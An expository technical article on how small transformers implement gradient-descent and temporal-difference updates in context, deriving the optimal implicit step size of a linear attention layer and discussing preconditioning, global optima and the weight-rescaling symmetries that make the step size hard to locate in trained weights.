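# Finding the implicit learning rate of transformers that run gradient-descent or temporal-difference updates in context

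## What a learning rate inside a forward pass would be

In-context learning is when a model improves at a task using examples in its prompt, while its weights stay the same. Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, are known for this. For example, a language model that is shown a few French words with their English translations will translate the next French word. Training sets the weights, and a forward pass (one run of the prompt through the network) uses them without changing them.

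In small transformers trained on numerical tasks, researchers have found forward passes that match an ordinary learning algorithm step for step. The algorithms are gradient descent, which fits a model to data by repeated corrections, and temporal-difference learning, its relative in reinforcement learning. Both need a learning rate, or step size, which sets the size of each correction. A programmer who runs gradient descent chooses this number, but nobody enters one for the algorithm inside the forward pass. If the match is real, the number must come from the transformer's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes from the prompt) or the prompt itself. Finding the implicit learning rate means working out which of these it comes from.

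### A prompt that poses a regression problem

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) made in-context learning easy to study by using prompts that list inputs with their outputs, $x_1, f(x_1), \dots, x_k, f(x_k)$, and end with a new input $x_{\text{query}}$. The model has to predict $f(x_{\text{query}})$. Each training prompt used a new linear function $f(x) = w^\top x$ in 20 dimensions, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising a single function. After 20 examples, the point at which least squares recovers the function exactly, the 12-layer transformer had a normalised squared error of 0.02, and after 40 examples 0.0006. It was trained on 32 million functions, but the best of those would still have left an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt. The weights must therefore contain some procedure for regression, though we can't identify which one from the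 error curve alone.

We can work through a much smaller prompt by hand. It has the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ and the query $x = 3$. The function is $y = 2x$, so the right answer is 6.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A transformer processes its prompt as a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector. In language, a token is a piece of a word. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) mostly used one token per example in its regression experiments, with the input and output stacked in a single vector. The query's token has a zero in place of the output. The small prompt becomes $(1,2)$, $(2,4)$, $(3,0)$, and the prediction appears where the zero was.

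Each token has a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this stream and adds its output back in. This makes it natural to compare the layers to steps of an iterative algorithm, since each layer can adjust the prediction left by the layers before it.

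Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token vector $x_t$ into a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$, a key $k_t = W_K x_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V x_t$. Softmax attention, the standard kind, then computes

$$y_t = \sum_{\tau} \alpha_{t,\tau}\, v_\tau, \qquad \alpha_{t,\tau} = \frac{\exp(k_\tau^\top q_t)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp(k_{\tau'}^\top q_t)}.$$

The dot product of key and query gives each context token a score. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. The matrix $W_O$ then maps this output into the residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out, these matrices act only in pairs. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, here called the score path, determines each context token's weight. The product $W_O W_V$, here called the value path, determines what goes into the residual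 stream and how large it is.

Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so that the scores multiply the values directly:

$$y_t = \sum_\tau (k_\tau^\top q_t)\, v_\tau = \Big(\sum_\tau v_\tau k_\tau^\top\Big) q_t.$$

*Transformers are RNNs* (2020) introduced a version of linear attention to reduce the compute needed to process long sequences. The second form of the equation is the useful one here, and *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) derives it in detail. If only the examples supply keys and values, the matrix in brackets depends on the examples and not on the query. The matrix is then a small linear model, built from the context and applied to the query.

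Without the softmax, the sum grows with the number of examples, $N$, unless something divides it by $N$. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023) builds the division into the layer by replacing the softmax with a mean. Von Oswald and colleagues use a plain sum, so the trained weights have to include the factor of $1/N$. The choice is only a convention, but a step size read off under one convention is wrong by a factor of $N$ under the other.

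### Gradient descent and its step size

Gradient descent starts from a guess and moves it downhill on a loss, a measure of how badly the guess fits. For a linear model $\hat y = Wx$ and $N$ examples, write $r_i = y_i - Wx_i$ for the part of the $i$-th output that the model misses. The squared error that von Oswald and colleagues use, and one gradient step on it, are then

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \lVert r_i\rVert^2, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla L(W) = W + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i r_i\,x_i^\top.$$

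The factor $\eta$ is the step size. On the small prompt, starting from $w = 0$, the gradient is $-\tfrac12(2\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 2) = -5$. One step gives $w = 5\eta$, and the prediction for $x = 3$ is $15\eta$.

A linear attention layer that uses the inputs as keys and queries and the outputs as values computes the sum $2\cdot(1\cdot 3) + 4\cdot(2\cdot 3) = 30$ at the query. Multiplying by $\eta/N = \eta/2$ gives $15\eta$ again. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote out weights that make this match exact for any linear regression prompt.

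How far a step of a given size gets depends on curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes. For the squared error it is the matrix $H = \frac1N\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, which contains the inputs and nothing else. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ give the curvature along its eigenvectors. A gradient step multiplies the remaining error along eigenvector $j$ by $1 - \eta\lambda_j$, the contraction factor. The small prompt has one direction, with $\lambda = (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5$:

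| Step size $\eta$ | Contraction factor | $w$ after one step | Prediction at $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.8 | −1 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.9 | −1.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

At 0.8 the guess overshoots by exactly as much as it fell short before, and above 0.8 the error grows with each step. In general, repeated steps converge only if $\eta < 2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) restates the textbook result that, above this limit, the iterates oscillate along the corresponding eigenvector with exponentially growing size. The paper also shows that the training of deep networks often exceeds the limit without diverging. The limit still applies here because the loss that a regression prompt defines is quadratic.

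A single step size can't be ideal for directions with different eigenvalues. Suppose the eigenvalues are 2.5 and 0.1. A step size of 0.4 removes all the error in the steep direction but leaves 96% of it in the shallow one. The best compromise, $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max}) \approx 0.77$, still leaves 92% of the error in each direction and flips its sign in the steep one. A preconditioner avoids this by replacing the single number $\eta$ with a matrix, which gives each direction its own step size.

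The scale of the inputs also matters. Doubling every input quadruples the curvature, so a step size of 0.4 on the small prompt would then give a contraction factor of −3. Von Oswald and colleagues saw this effect in a trained layer. When inputs came from a wider range than in training, the layer's loss rose steeply, as did the loss of gradient descent with a step size tuned for the original range. The two loss curves agreed, which is expected if the layer uses a fixed step size but hard to explain if it solves each regression from scratch.

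### Temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning deals with agents that collect rewards over time. Policy evaluation is the part of it that asks how much reward to expect from each state under a fixed way of acting, the policy. Later rewards count for less: the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies the value of the next state, so that a reward $k$ steps further off shrinks by $\gamma^k$. The value of a state $s$ is

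$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s\right].$$

A linear estimate of it is $w^\top\phi(s)$, where the vector $\phi(s)$ describes the state by its features.

TD(0), the simplest temporal-difference method, learns $w$ from single transitions. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives the reward $R$, the method computes the TD error and corrects $w$ in proportion:

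$$\delta = R + \gamma\, w^\top\phi(s') - w^\top\phi(s), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,\phi(s).$$

Suppose the current state has an estimated value of 5, the next state 6, the reward is 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. The TD error is $1 + 0.9 \times 6 - 5 = 1.4$, so the current state looks better than its estimate. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of that 1.4 goes into the new weights.

The TD(0) update resembles gradient descent on a squared error with $R + \gamma w^\top\phi(s')$ as the label, except that this label contains $w$ and so changes whenever $w$ does. TD(0) treats the label as a constant and differentiates only the estimate for the current state, so it is called a semi-gradient method. Differentiating the squared TD error in full would replace $\phi(s)$ in the update with $\phi(s) - \gamma\phi(s')$, which gives a different algorithm, the residual gradient method. Wang, Blaser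 and colleagues (2024) stress in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that TD(0) is not gradient descent.

Averaged over $n$ transitions, a TD step multiplies the error in $w$ by $I - \alpha A$, where $A = \frac1n\sum_j \phi_j(\phi_j - \gamma\phi_{j+1})^\top$. The matrix $A$ takes the place of the curvature in gradient descent, but it generally isn't symmetric and its eigenvalues can be complex, so the limit $2/\lambda_{\max}$ on $\alpha$ doesn't apply directly. Anyone looking for $\alpha$ also has to find $\gamma$, because it is part of the TD error that $\alpha$ multiplies.

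### Can implement, does implement, and where the number sits

One meaning of "transformers do gradient descent" is that some setting of the weights makes the forward pass carry out the update. Von Oswald and colleagues prove this by construction for gradient descent, and Wang and colleagues do so for TD(0). Existence is easy to establish, though. Wang and colleagues also construct weights for the residual gradient method, for TD($\lambda$), which spreads each correction over earlier states, and for a variant of TD that works with average rewards. The constructions establish only that the architecture can implement each of these algorithms.

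A stronger claim is that training takes a network from random weights to such a setting. Evidence for this has to come from trained networks, preferably many of them, with no weights fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer linear transformer, with the same weights in every layer and every matrix entry free to change, on 4,000 randomly generated processes. Averaged over 30 random starts, the learned matrices came close to the TD(0) pattern, not to that of the residual gradient. TD did not emerge when the researchers kept the transition probabilities or the features the same across tasks, so the claim depends on the training tasks as well as the network. Why training ends there is only partly understood. For one layer, they proved that once the weights are in a certain family containing TD solutions, the expected training update keeps them in it, but they did not prove that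 training must get there.

Matching predictions are weaker evidence than matching weights. Von Oswald and colleagues compared a trained layer's predictions, and their sensitivity to small changes in the query, with those of gradient descent on 10,000 validation tasks and found excellent agreement. They still warned that "the underlying algorithms could still be different", and they also compared the weights, changed the range of the inputs and applied the layer repeatedly.

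The claim about location is that a specific weight, activation or feature of the prompt sets the step size. None of the evidence so far establishes this. In their one-layer comparison, von Oswald and colleagues chose $\eta$ for the gradient-descent control by searching for the value that gave the lowest loss over 10,000 tasks. Agreement with the control shows how big the trained layer's step is, but not which part of the layer sets that size. Wang and colleagues rescaled their two learned matrices before plotting them because different scalings give the same transformer. The resulting plot shows the shape of the update, but not which matrix sets its size.

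Testing a claim about where the learning rate is located requires an intervention. The test is to multiply the candidate by a known factor, leave everything else unchanged, and check on many prompts that the correction to the prediction grows by the expected amount and keeps its direction. More than one candidate may pass this test.

### A definition by effect on the output

It is safer to define the step size by what it does to the output and to look for its source afterwards. Fix the loss, including the $1/N$, and the starting guess $W_0$. The step size of a layer is then the number $\eta$ for which

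$$\hat y_{\text{after}} - \hat y_{\text{before}} = -\eta\,\nabla L(W_0)\,x_{\text{query}}$$

holds on every prompt from a stated range. For TD, the average of $\delta\,\phi(s)$ over the context takes the place of the negative gradient, and $\alpha$ that of $\eta$.

The condition "on every prompt" matters because a single prompt cannot show that a model takes a gradient step. A model that answers 1.5 to the small prompt has a fitted step size of 0.1, but in one dimension any answer equals $15\eta$ for some $\eta$. A model that solved the regression exactly would answer 6 and get a fitted value of 0.4, which is one divided by the curvature and so changes with the inputs. A fitted value that varies across prompts may mean that the step size depends partly on the prompt, or that the model takes no step and the fitted value reflects something else.

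Even if the implicit learning rate holds steady at 0.1, the value 0.1 need not appear anywhere in the network. Linear attention multiplies the score path by the value path, and with two in-context examples the product has to supply $\eta/N = 0.05$. The two paths could contribute factors of 0.5 and 0.1, or 0.05 and 1. There is also no reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to hold the learning rate. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the stream, together with all the matrices that act on it, doesn't change the model's behaviour.

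The learning rate also depends on which loss the update is taken to reduce. In Irie and Gershman's catalogue of related designs, linear attention's additive update $v_t k_t^\top$ is a gradient step on the loss $-v_t^\top W k_t$ with a learning rate of exactly 1. With suitable weights, the same arithmetic is also a gradient step of size $\eta$ on the squared error. The catalogue also includes DeltaNet, an architecture whose update is $\eta_t(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)k_t^\top$ (leaving out a function applied to the keys). Its designers included the learning rate $\eta_t$ explicitly, so it can be found in the code.

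In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer block, an attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network, gives the same output if the context is removed and the feed-forward weights are changed in the right way. Adding the context tokens one at a time then produces a sequence of weight changes, which they write as gradient descent with learning rate $1/\lVert A(x)\rVert^2$, where $A(x)$ is the attention output for the query alone. The formula holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, and the hardware never performs the computation it describes. They note that any sequence of additive updates can be written as gradient descent if one may choose a new loss at every step. A learning rate obtained this way is algebraically correct, but it is not evidence that training has put a learning algorithm in the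 block. The squared error therefore has to be specified as the loss before the fit begins.

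## Deriving the step size of one linear attention layer

If the loss is the squared error, we can calculate the step size of a single linear attention layer before training it. We first find weights that make the layer take a gradient step of any size we choose, then find the size that gives the lowest average error on the training prompts.

### The construction line by line

Von Oswald and colleagues supply the weights. Let $n$ be the number of examples. Each weight matrix has a block for the input part of a token and a block for the output part:

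$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_O = \frac{\eta}{n}\,I.$$

The key and query matrices keep the input and delete the output, so the score between context token $i$ and token $j$ is just $x_i^\top x_j$. The value matrix turns context token $i$ into $(0,\; W_0x_i - y_i)$, which is the residual $r_i$ of the starting model with its sign reversed, placed in the output slot. The output matrix multiplies everything by $\eta/n$. Added up over the context, this changes the output slot of token $j$ to

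$$y_j + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (W_0x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top x_j \;=\; y_j - \Delta W\,x_j, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,x_i^\top,$$

and $\Delta W$ is exactly the weight change from one gradient step. The input slot receives zeros and stays as it was.

The query's output slot starts at $-W_0x_{\text{query}}$. After the layer it contains $-(W_0+\Delta W)x_{\text{query}}$, and multiplying by $-1$ at the end gives the prediction after one step. On the small prompt with examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and a starting weight of 1, the reversed residuals are $-1$ and $-2$. Their scores with the query $x=3$ are 3 and 6, so the weighted sum is $-15$. Scaling this sum by $\eta/2$ and adding it to the slot changes the slot from $-3$ to $-3-7.5\eta$, so the prediction is $3+7.5\eta$. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same prediction, since the gradient at $w=1$ is $-2.5$ and $(1+2.5\eta)\cdot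 3 = 3+7.5\eta$.

The layer also changes the context tokens. It replaces each $y_i$ with $y_i-\Delta W x_i$ and leaves the linear model $W_0$ unchanged. The loss is the same as if the layer had updated $W_0$ to $W_0+\Delta W$, because subtracting $\Delta W x_i$ from $y_i$ has the same effect on the residual as adding it to the prediction. A second layer can therefore continue from the first layer's result.

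Most experiments have $W_0=0$, which is why the query token in the earlier examples had a zero in its output slot. The construction takes keys and values only from the context tokens, whereas ordinary self-attention also includes the query token. When $W_0=0$, the query token's value is zero, so including it doesn't change the result. With any other $W_0$, its value would be $2W_0x_{\text{query}}$, which would add a term that isn't in the gradient. Von Oswald and colleagues report that layers trained from small initial weights satisfy $W_0\approx 0$.

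Every value of $\eta$ gives a valid set of weights, so the construction doesn't determine it. $\eta$ also doesn't have to be in $W_O$. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) puts it in the value matrix, while *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) puts it in the score path. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) restates the construction and lists its assumptions, including no softmax, input and output in one token, and a start at zero. It adds that practical transformers violate these assumptions, so the construction shouldn't count as an explanation of what those models do.

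### The step size with the lowest training loss

Training settles the value of $\eta$, because some step sizes give a lower average error than others. Suppose the inputs have $d$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates, the task weights $w$ do too, and the outputs are $y_i = w^\top x_i + \varepsilon_i$ with noise of variance $s$. Starting from zero, one gradient step produces the weights $\eta g$, where $g=\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$. The query input is also standard Gaussian and independent of the rest, so the mean squared error in predicting $w^\top x_{\text{query}}$ is

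$$\mathbb E\lVert \eta g - w\rVert^2 = \eta^2\,\mathbb E\lVert g\rVert^2 - 2\eta\,\mathbb E[g^\top w] + \mathbb E\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

This is a parabola in $\eta$ with its minimum at

$$\eta^* = \frac{\mathbb E[g^\top w]}{\mathbb E\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

To compute the numerator, we write $g = Hw + \frac1n\sum_i\varepsilon_i x_i$, where $H$ is the prompt's curvature matrix. Over prompts, $H$ averages to the identity and the noise averages to zero, so $\mathbb E[g^\top w]=\mathbb E\lVert w\rVert^2=d$.

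The denominator takes slightly more work. The noise contributes $sd/n$. The rest is

$$\mathbb E\lVert Hw\rVert^2 = \mathbb E\,\mathrm{tr}(H^2) = \frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E\,(x_i^\top x_j)^2 .$$

When $i=j$ the term is $\mathbb E\lVert x\rVert^4 = d(d+2)$, and there are $n$ of those. The other $n(n-1)$ terms are $d$ each. Together they come to $d(n+d+1)/n$, and so

$$\eta^* = \frac{d}{d\,(n+d+1+s)/n} = \frac{n}{n+d+1+s}.$$

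With $d=10$ and no noise, this is $10/21\approx 0.476$ for prompts of 10 examples and $40/51\approx 0.784$ for prompts of 40.

The best step size is less than 1 because ten random inputs in ten dimensions are far from evenly spread, so the curvature within a prompt varies by direction. A step of 1 would be perfect if every prompt had exactly the average curvature, which is 1 in every direction. The eigenvalues of $H$ average 1, but their squares average 2.1. The share of the squared error left after a step is the average of the squared contraction factor, $1-2\eta+2.1\eta^2$. At $\eta=1$ this equals 1.1, so a full step would do worse than always predicting zero.

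At the best step size the share left is $1-\eta^*$, with or without noise. For $d=10$ and no noise:

| Examples per prompt, $n$ | $\eta^*$ | Error left at $\eta^*$ | Error left at $\eta=1$ | $\eta^*/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.476 | 52.4% | 110% | 0.048 |
| 40 | 0.784 | 21.6% | 27.5% | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.901 | 9.9% | 11% | 0.009 |

The last column gives $\eta^*/n = 1/(n+d+1+s)$, the value to look for in the weights of a layer that uses a plain sum. This value falls as training prompts get longer, although the step size $\eta^*$ rises.

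The minimum is also rather flat. For $n=d=10$, a step size off by 0.05, about a tenth of its value, raises the loss by only 1%. A trained layer can therefore have a nearly optimal loss even when its step size differs from the predicted one by an easily measurable amount.

### What the learned value depends on

The formula depends on the dimension, the noise level and the length of the training prompts, but not on the curvature of the individual prompt. A layer trained on one-dimensional Gaussian prompts with two examples should learn a step size of $2/(2+1+1)=0.5$. The small prompt would need 0.4, so this layer outputs 7.5 instead of 6. Further training on the same distribution wouldn't help, since 0.5 is already the best value for the average prompt.

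Noise makes the step smaller. With $n=d=10$, a noise variance of 10 reduces it from 0.476 to 0.323. The effect depends on the ratio $s=\sigma^2/\psi^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\psi^2$ is the variance of the task weights. Without noise, the step doesn't depend on the scale of the task weights.

The step size depends on the distribution of the inputs as well as their dimension. Von Oswald and colleagues drew inputs uniformly between $-1$ and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/3 and thinner tails than a Gaussian. Repeating the derivation for these inputs, with their ten dimensions and ten examples, gives a step size of 1.52, more than three times the Gaussian value of 0.476. Someone who expected the Gaussian value would wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't take a gradient step, or that training had failed.

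### Unequal variances and the learned preconditioner

Now let the inputs have a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ with unequal eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. A plain gradient step doesn't recover $w$ even with long prompts, because $H$ approaches $\Sigma$ and the step returns $\eta\Sigma w$. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) makes this point about the plain step. The layer can correct this by replacing the identity block in the score path with a symmetric matrix $A$. The scores become $x_i^\top A\,x_{\text{query}}$, and the weights after one step from zero become $Ag$ instead of $\eta g$, so $A$ is a preconditioner.

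The best $A$ follows from the same kind of minimisation. Setting the derivative of the expected error to zero gives $A\,\mathbb E[gg^\top]=\mathbb E[wg^\top]$. For task weights with unit variance in every direction, the right-hand side is $\Sigma$, and the Gaussian fourth moments give

$$\mathbb E[gg^\top] = \frac{n+1}{n}\,\Sigma^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)+s}{n}\,\Sigma, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A^* = \left(\frac{n+1}{n}\,\Sigma + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)+s}{n}\,I\right)^{-1}.$$

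Ahn and colleagues derived the case without noise, and Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) derived the general case in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* Setting $\Sigma=I$ recovers $n/(n+d+1+s)$.

Take the two eigenvalues from the earlier example, 2.5 and 0.1, and no noise. The contraction factors below are averages over prompts.

| Training prompts | Step size where $\lambda=2.5$ | Step size where $\lambda=0.1$ | Contraction factors |
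|---|---|---|---|
| $n=10$, equal task weights | 0.332 | 2.70 | 0.17 and 0.73 |
| $n=100$, equal task weights | 0.392 | 7.87 | 0.02 and 0.21 |
| $n=10$, task weights with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ | 0.308 | 7.69 | 0.23 and 0.23 |
| $n\to\infty$, either kind | 0.4 | 10 | 0 and 0 |

In the limit of long prompts, the preconditioner is $\Sigma^{-1}$ and the layer takes what Wu and colleagues describe as a Newton step, which uses the inverse curvature to reach the minimum in one step. This inverse is a constant learned during training, and the layer does not invert any matrix computed from the prompt.

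With ten examples, the shallow direction gets a step of 2.70, much less than 10, because of the trace term in $A^*$. Ahn and colleagues interpret this term as a regulariser that grows when examples are few and inputs vary a lot. In this example, about two-thirds of the gradient's mean square in the shallow direction comes from the *other* task weight, through chance correlations between the two input coordinates. A step of 10 would mostly amplify this contribution, which the trace term limits.

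The third row changes only the distribution of task weights. Mahankali and colleagues study this case, in which directions with small inputs have correspondingly large weights, and prove that the optimal preconditioner is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$. Changing variables to $\Sigma^{-1/2}x$ reduces the problem to the standard one, so the multiple is again $n/(n+d+1+s)$, here $10/13$. The inputs match those in the first row, but the shallow direction's step is nearly three times as large. Predicting the preconditioner therefore requires knowing both the covariance of the inputs and the distribution of tasks the layer was trained on.

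A layer can also be too narrow to have a useful step size in every direction. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) studies a one-layer linear attention model whose key and query matrices have limited rank, treating the context as a noisy measurement of the task. It finds that the optimal model keeps only the directions in which tasks vary most and shrinks its estimates by an amount that depends on the noise. The step size is zero in the other directions.

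A stored preconditioner is correct only for the covariance it was derived from. If training inputs have covariance $\Sigma$ and test inputs have $\Sigma'$, a layer given long prompts in both phases returns roughly $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma'w$. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layer tolerates changes in the tasks, and in the query when the prompt is long, but not changes in the distribution of the inputs. They tried to fix this by varying the input covariance between training prompts, but the layer still didn't tolerate such changes, even though training reached a global minimum.

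A scalar example with $n=d=10$ illustrates why. Half the prompts have inputs of variance 1 and the other half have inputs of variance 4, so the ideal step sizes are 0.476 and 0.119, respectively. The best single value is 0.125, close to the second group's ideal, because prompts with large inputs also have the largest errors. With this value, the layer removes on average only an eighth of the first group's error per step. It cannot adjust its step size to the prompt.

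### Global optima

The derivations above assume that the layer takes a gradient step, possibly a preconditioned one, and determine only its size. But training can change every weight. It could make the score path use the outputs or the value path mix in the inputs, and the layer would then no longer take a gradient step.

Ahn and colleagues allow every entry of both paths to vary. For Gaussian inputs with any covariance, task weights with unit variance and no noise, they prove that the weights with $A^*$ in the score path are a global minimiser of the training loss, up to rescaling. The proof doesn't rule out other weights that reach the same loss but compute something different.

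For equal variances and noisy outputs, Mahankali and colleagues do exclude it. They prove that *every* global minimiser outputs a multiple of $\sum_i y_ix_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$, which is the prediction after one gradient step from zero weights. They start from ridge regression, least squares with a penalty on large weights, which is the best possible predictor here. The training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied weights and the ridge solution. One layer of linear attention can't reproduce that solution, because it would have to invert a matrix built from the inputs. The global minimisers are therefore the layers that make this average squared distance as small as possible.

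Two symmetries of the data distribution determine the optimal layer. Flipping the signs of the task weights and the noise produces an equally likely dataset in which every output changes sign, so all averages with an odd number of outputs are zero. Rotating the inputs also leaves the distribution unchanged, so the remaining averages must be multiples of the identity. Replacing the ridge solution with $\eta\sum_i y_ix_i$ for one particular $\eta$ therefore changes the loss only by a constant, and a layer minimises the loss exactly when it outputs that step.

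Their $\eta$ is the step size derived above divided by $n$, because their loss omits the $1/n$. They write it as a ratio of two expectations, one of which contains the ridge solution. The ridge solution is the average of $w$ given the examples, so $w$ can replace it in the expectation, and the ratio reduces to $1/(n+d+1+s)$.

The proof depends little on the task being linear. Mahankali and colleagues extend it to outputs from random nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with random Gaussian weights, provided that rotating the inputs or flipping the sign of the outputs doesn't change the distribution of functions. The optimal layer still takes one gradient step on a *linear* regression loss, though the step size may differ. A clean gradient step in a layer is therefore weak evidence that its training tasks were linear.

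The symmetry under sign flips does matter, however. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024) considers task weights with a non-zero mean, as when all tasks share a common component. Linear attention alone can't remove the resulting error, because the step would ideally start from the shared component but the query's output slot starts at zero. Adding a linear feed-forward layer reduces this error.

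### Whether training gets there

The loss depends on the product of the two paths, so it isn't convex in them, and training may not find the global minimum. Wu and colleagues avoid this by training $A$ directly. The loss is then convex with a unique minimum at $A^*$, and they can study how many training tasks are necessary. With equal input variances, their bound on the extra error after $T$ tasks is proportional to $d^2/T$, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound is smaller when most of the variance lies in a few directions. They leave training the ordinary attention weights to future work.

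Zhang and colleagues analyse the two paths separately. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the transformer's weights, using the average loss over infinitely many noiseless prompts. (The learning rate of this outer training is different from the $\eta$ inside the layer.) They prove that gradient flow converges to a global minimum with the preconditioner $A^*$.

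The theorem requires the value path to start with a single non-zero entry, which copies outputs to the output slot, and the score path to start with a random positive semidefinite matrix in its input block and zeros elsewhere. The two must start with the same norm, and their common scale must be small, below about 0.55 for $n=d=10$. The blocks that could take the layer away from gradient descent therefore start at zero. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether training converges to this solution from other random starts. *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions* (2024) extends the convergence result to tasks from a mixture of several linear models, but again with a structured start and coefficients that average to zero. For ordinary random starts, the evidence that training ends at this solution is experimental.

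Zhang and colleagues also give the exact values to which the weights in each path converge. With equal input variances, $n=d=10$ and no noise, the entry in the value path converges to 1.227 and the diagonal of the score path to 0.388. Their product is the predicted 0.476.

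## Removing the ambiguity of weight rescaling

The step size of 0.476 is the product of 1.227 and 0.388. Any other pair with the same product gives the same predictions, so neither number is a learning rate by itself. To read a step size off a trained layer, we need to know which changes to the weights don't change the output, and report a quantity that those changes don't affect.

### Trading the value path against the score path

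Suppose the score path multiplies each product $x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$ by a gain $s$, the value path multiplies each output $y_i$ by a gain $v$, and the layer averages over the $N$ examples. Starting from zero, the prediction is

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (v\,y_i)(s\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}),$$

so the step size is $\eta = vs$. Multiplying $v$ by any nonzero number and dividing $s$ by it changes nothing. Here are two layers on the small prompt, with examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and the query $x=3$:

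| Value gain | Score gain | Scores | Values | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 and 1.5 | 4 and 8 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 7.5 |

Both take a gradient step of size 0.5. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that the weights in their construction can be rescaled this way, and Ahn and colleagues state their global minimum only up to such a rescaling. Anyone comparing trained weights with a construction therefore has to correct for scale first.

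The rescaling factor can be negative. Gains of $-1$ and $-0.5$ give the same layer as gains of $1$ and $0.5$, so a negative value gain doesn't mean that the layer does gradient ascent on the loss. The sign of the step also depends on the readout, not only on the product of the gains. In Ahn and colleagues' solution for $n=d=10$, the value gain is 1 and the score gain is $-0.476$, so their product is negative. But the model's prediction is *minus* the content of the query's output slot, which cancels the negative sign.

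Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, prove that if two linear attention layers give the same output on every sequence of at least two tokens, their score and value paths differ only by such a rescaling, with two exceptions. The exceptions are layers that always output zero and layers whose two paths both have rank one, which include layers for one-dimensional regression. In a one-dimensional regression layer, the score path could compare the *outputs* with the query while the value path copies the *inputs*, and the sum $\sum_i (y_i x_{\text{query}})\,x_i$ would be the same as before. So in one dimension we can't infer from the predictions that the value path carries the outputs. With two or more input dimensions, a score path that takes a step in every direction has rank at least two, so this swap is impossible.

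The theorem assumes that we see the layer's whole output. A regression model uses only one number from that output, and Zhang and colleagues note that this number depends only on the last row of the value path and on the score-path columns that multiply the query's input. In a one-layer model, the remaining entries can take any value without affecting it, so the norm of a whole matrix may be large for reasons unrelated to the step.

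Using several linear heads adds more ambiguity, because their contributions add up and only the sum of their step sizes affects the prediction. For example, two heads with step sizes of 0.3 and 0.2 give the same layer as two heads with step sizes of 2 and $-1.5$.

Henry and colleagues show that in a stack of linear attention layers without skip connections, one layer can be scaled up if others are scaled down to compensate. They expect skip connections to break this symmetry. Their argument holds for scale moved between layers, because the residual stream still contains the original tokens at their original size. But scale can still be moved between the two paths inside a layer, because only their product is added to the stream.

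### Four matrices instead of two paths

Each path is a product of two matrices. The score path $W_Q^\top W_K$ stays the same if we replace $W_K$ by $CW_K$ and $W_Q$ by $C^{-\top}W_Q$, for any invertible matrix $C$. In one dimension, a score gain of 0.5 could come from a key weight of 10 and a query weight of 0.05. In a head of width 64, $C$ has 4,096 free entries, and the value and output matrices allow a second change of basis of the same size. A coordinate of the key vector can therefore become any mixture of the old coordinates without changing the output.

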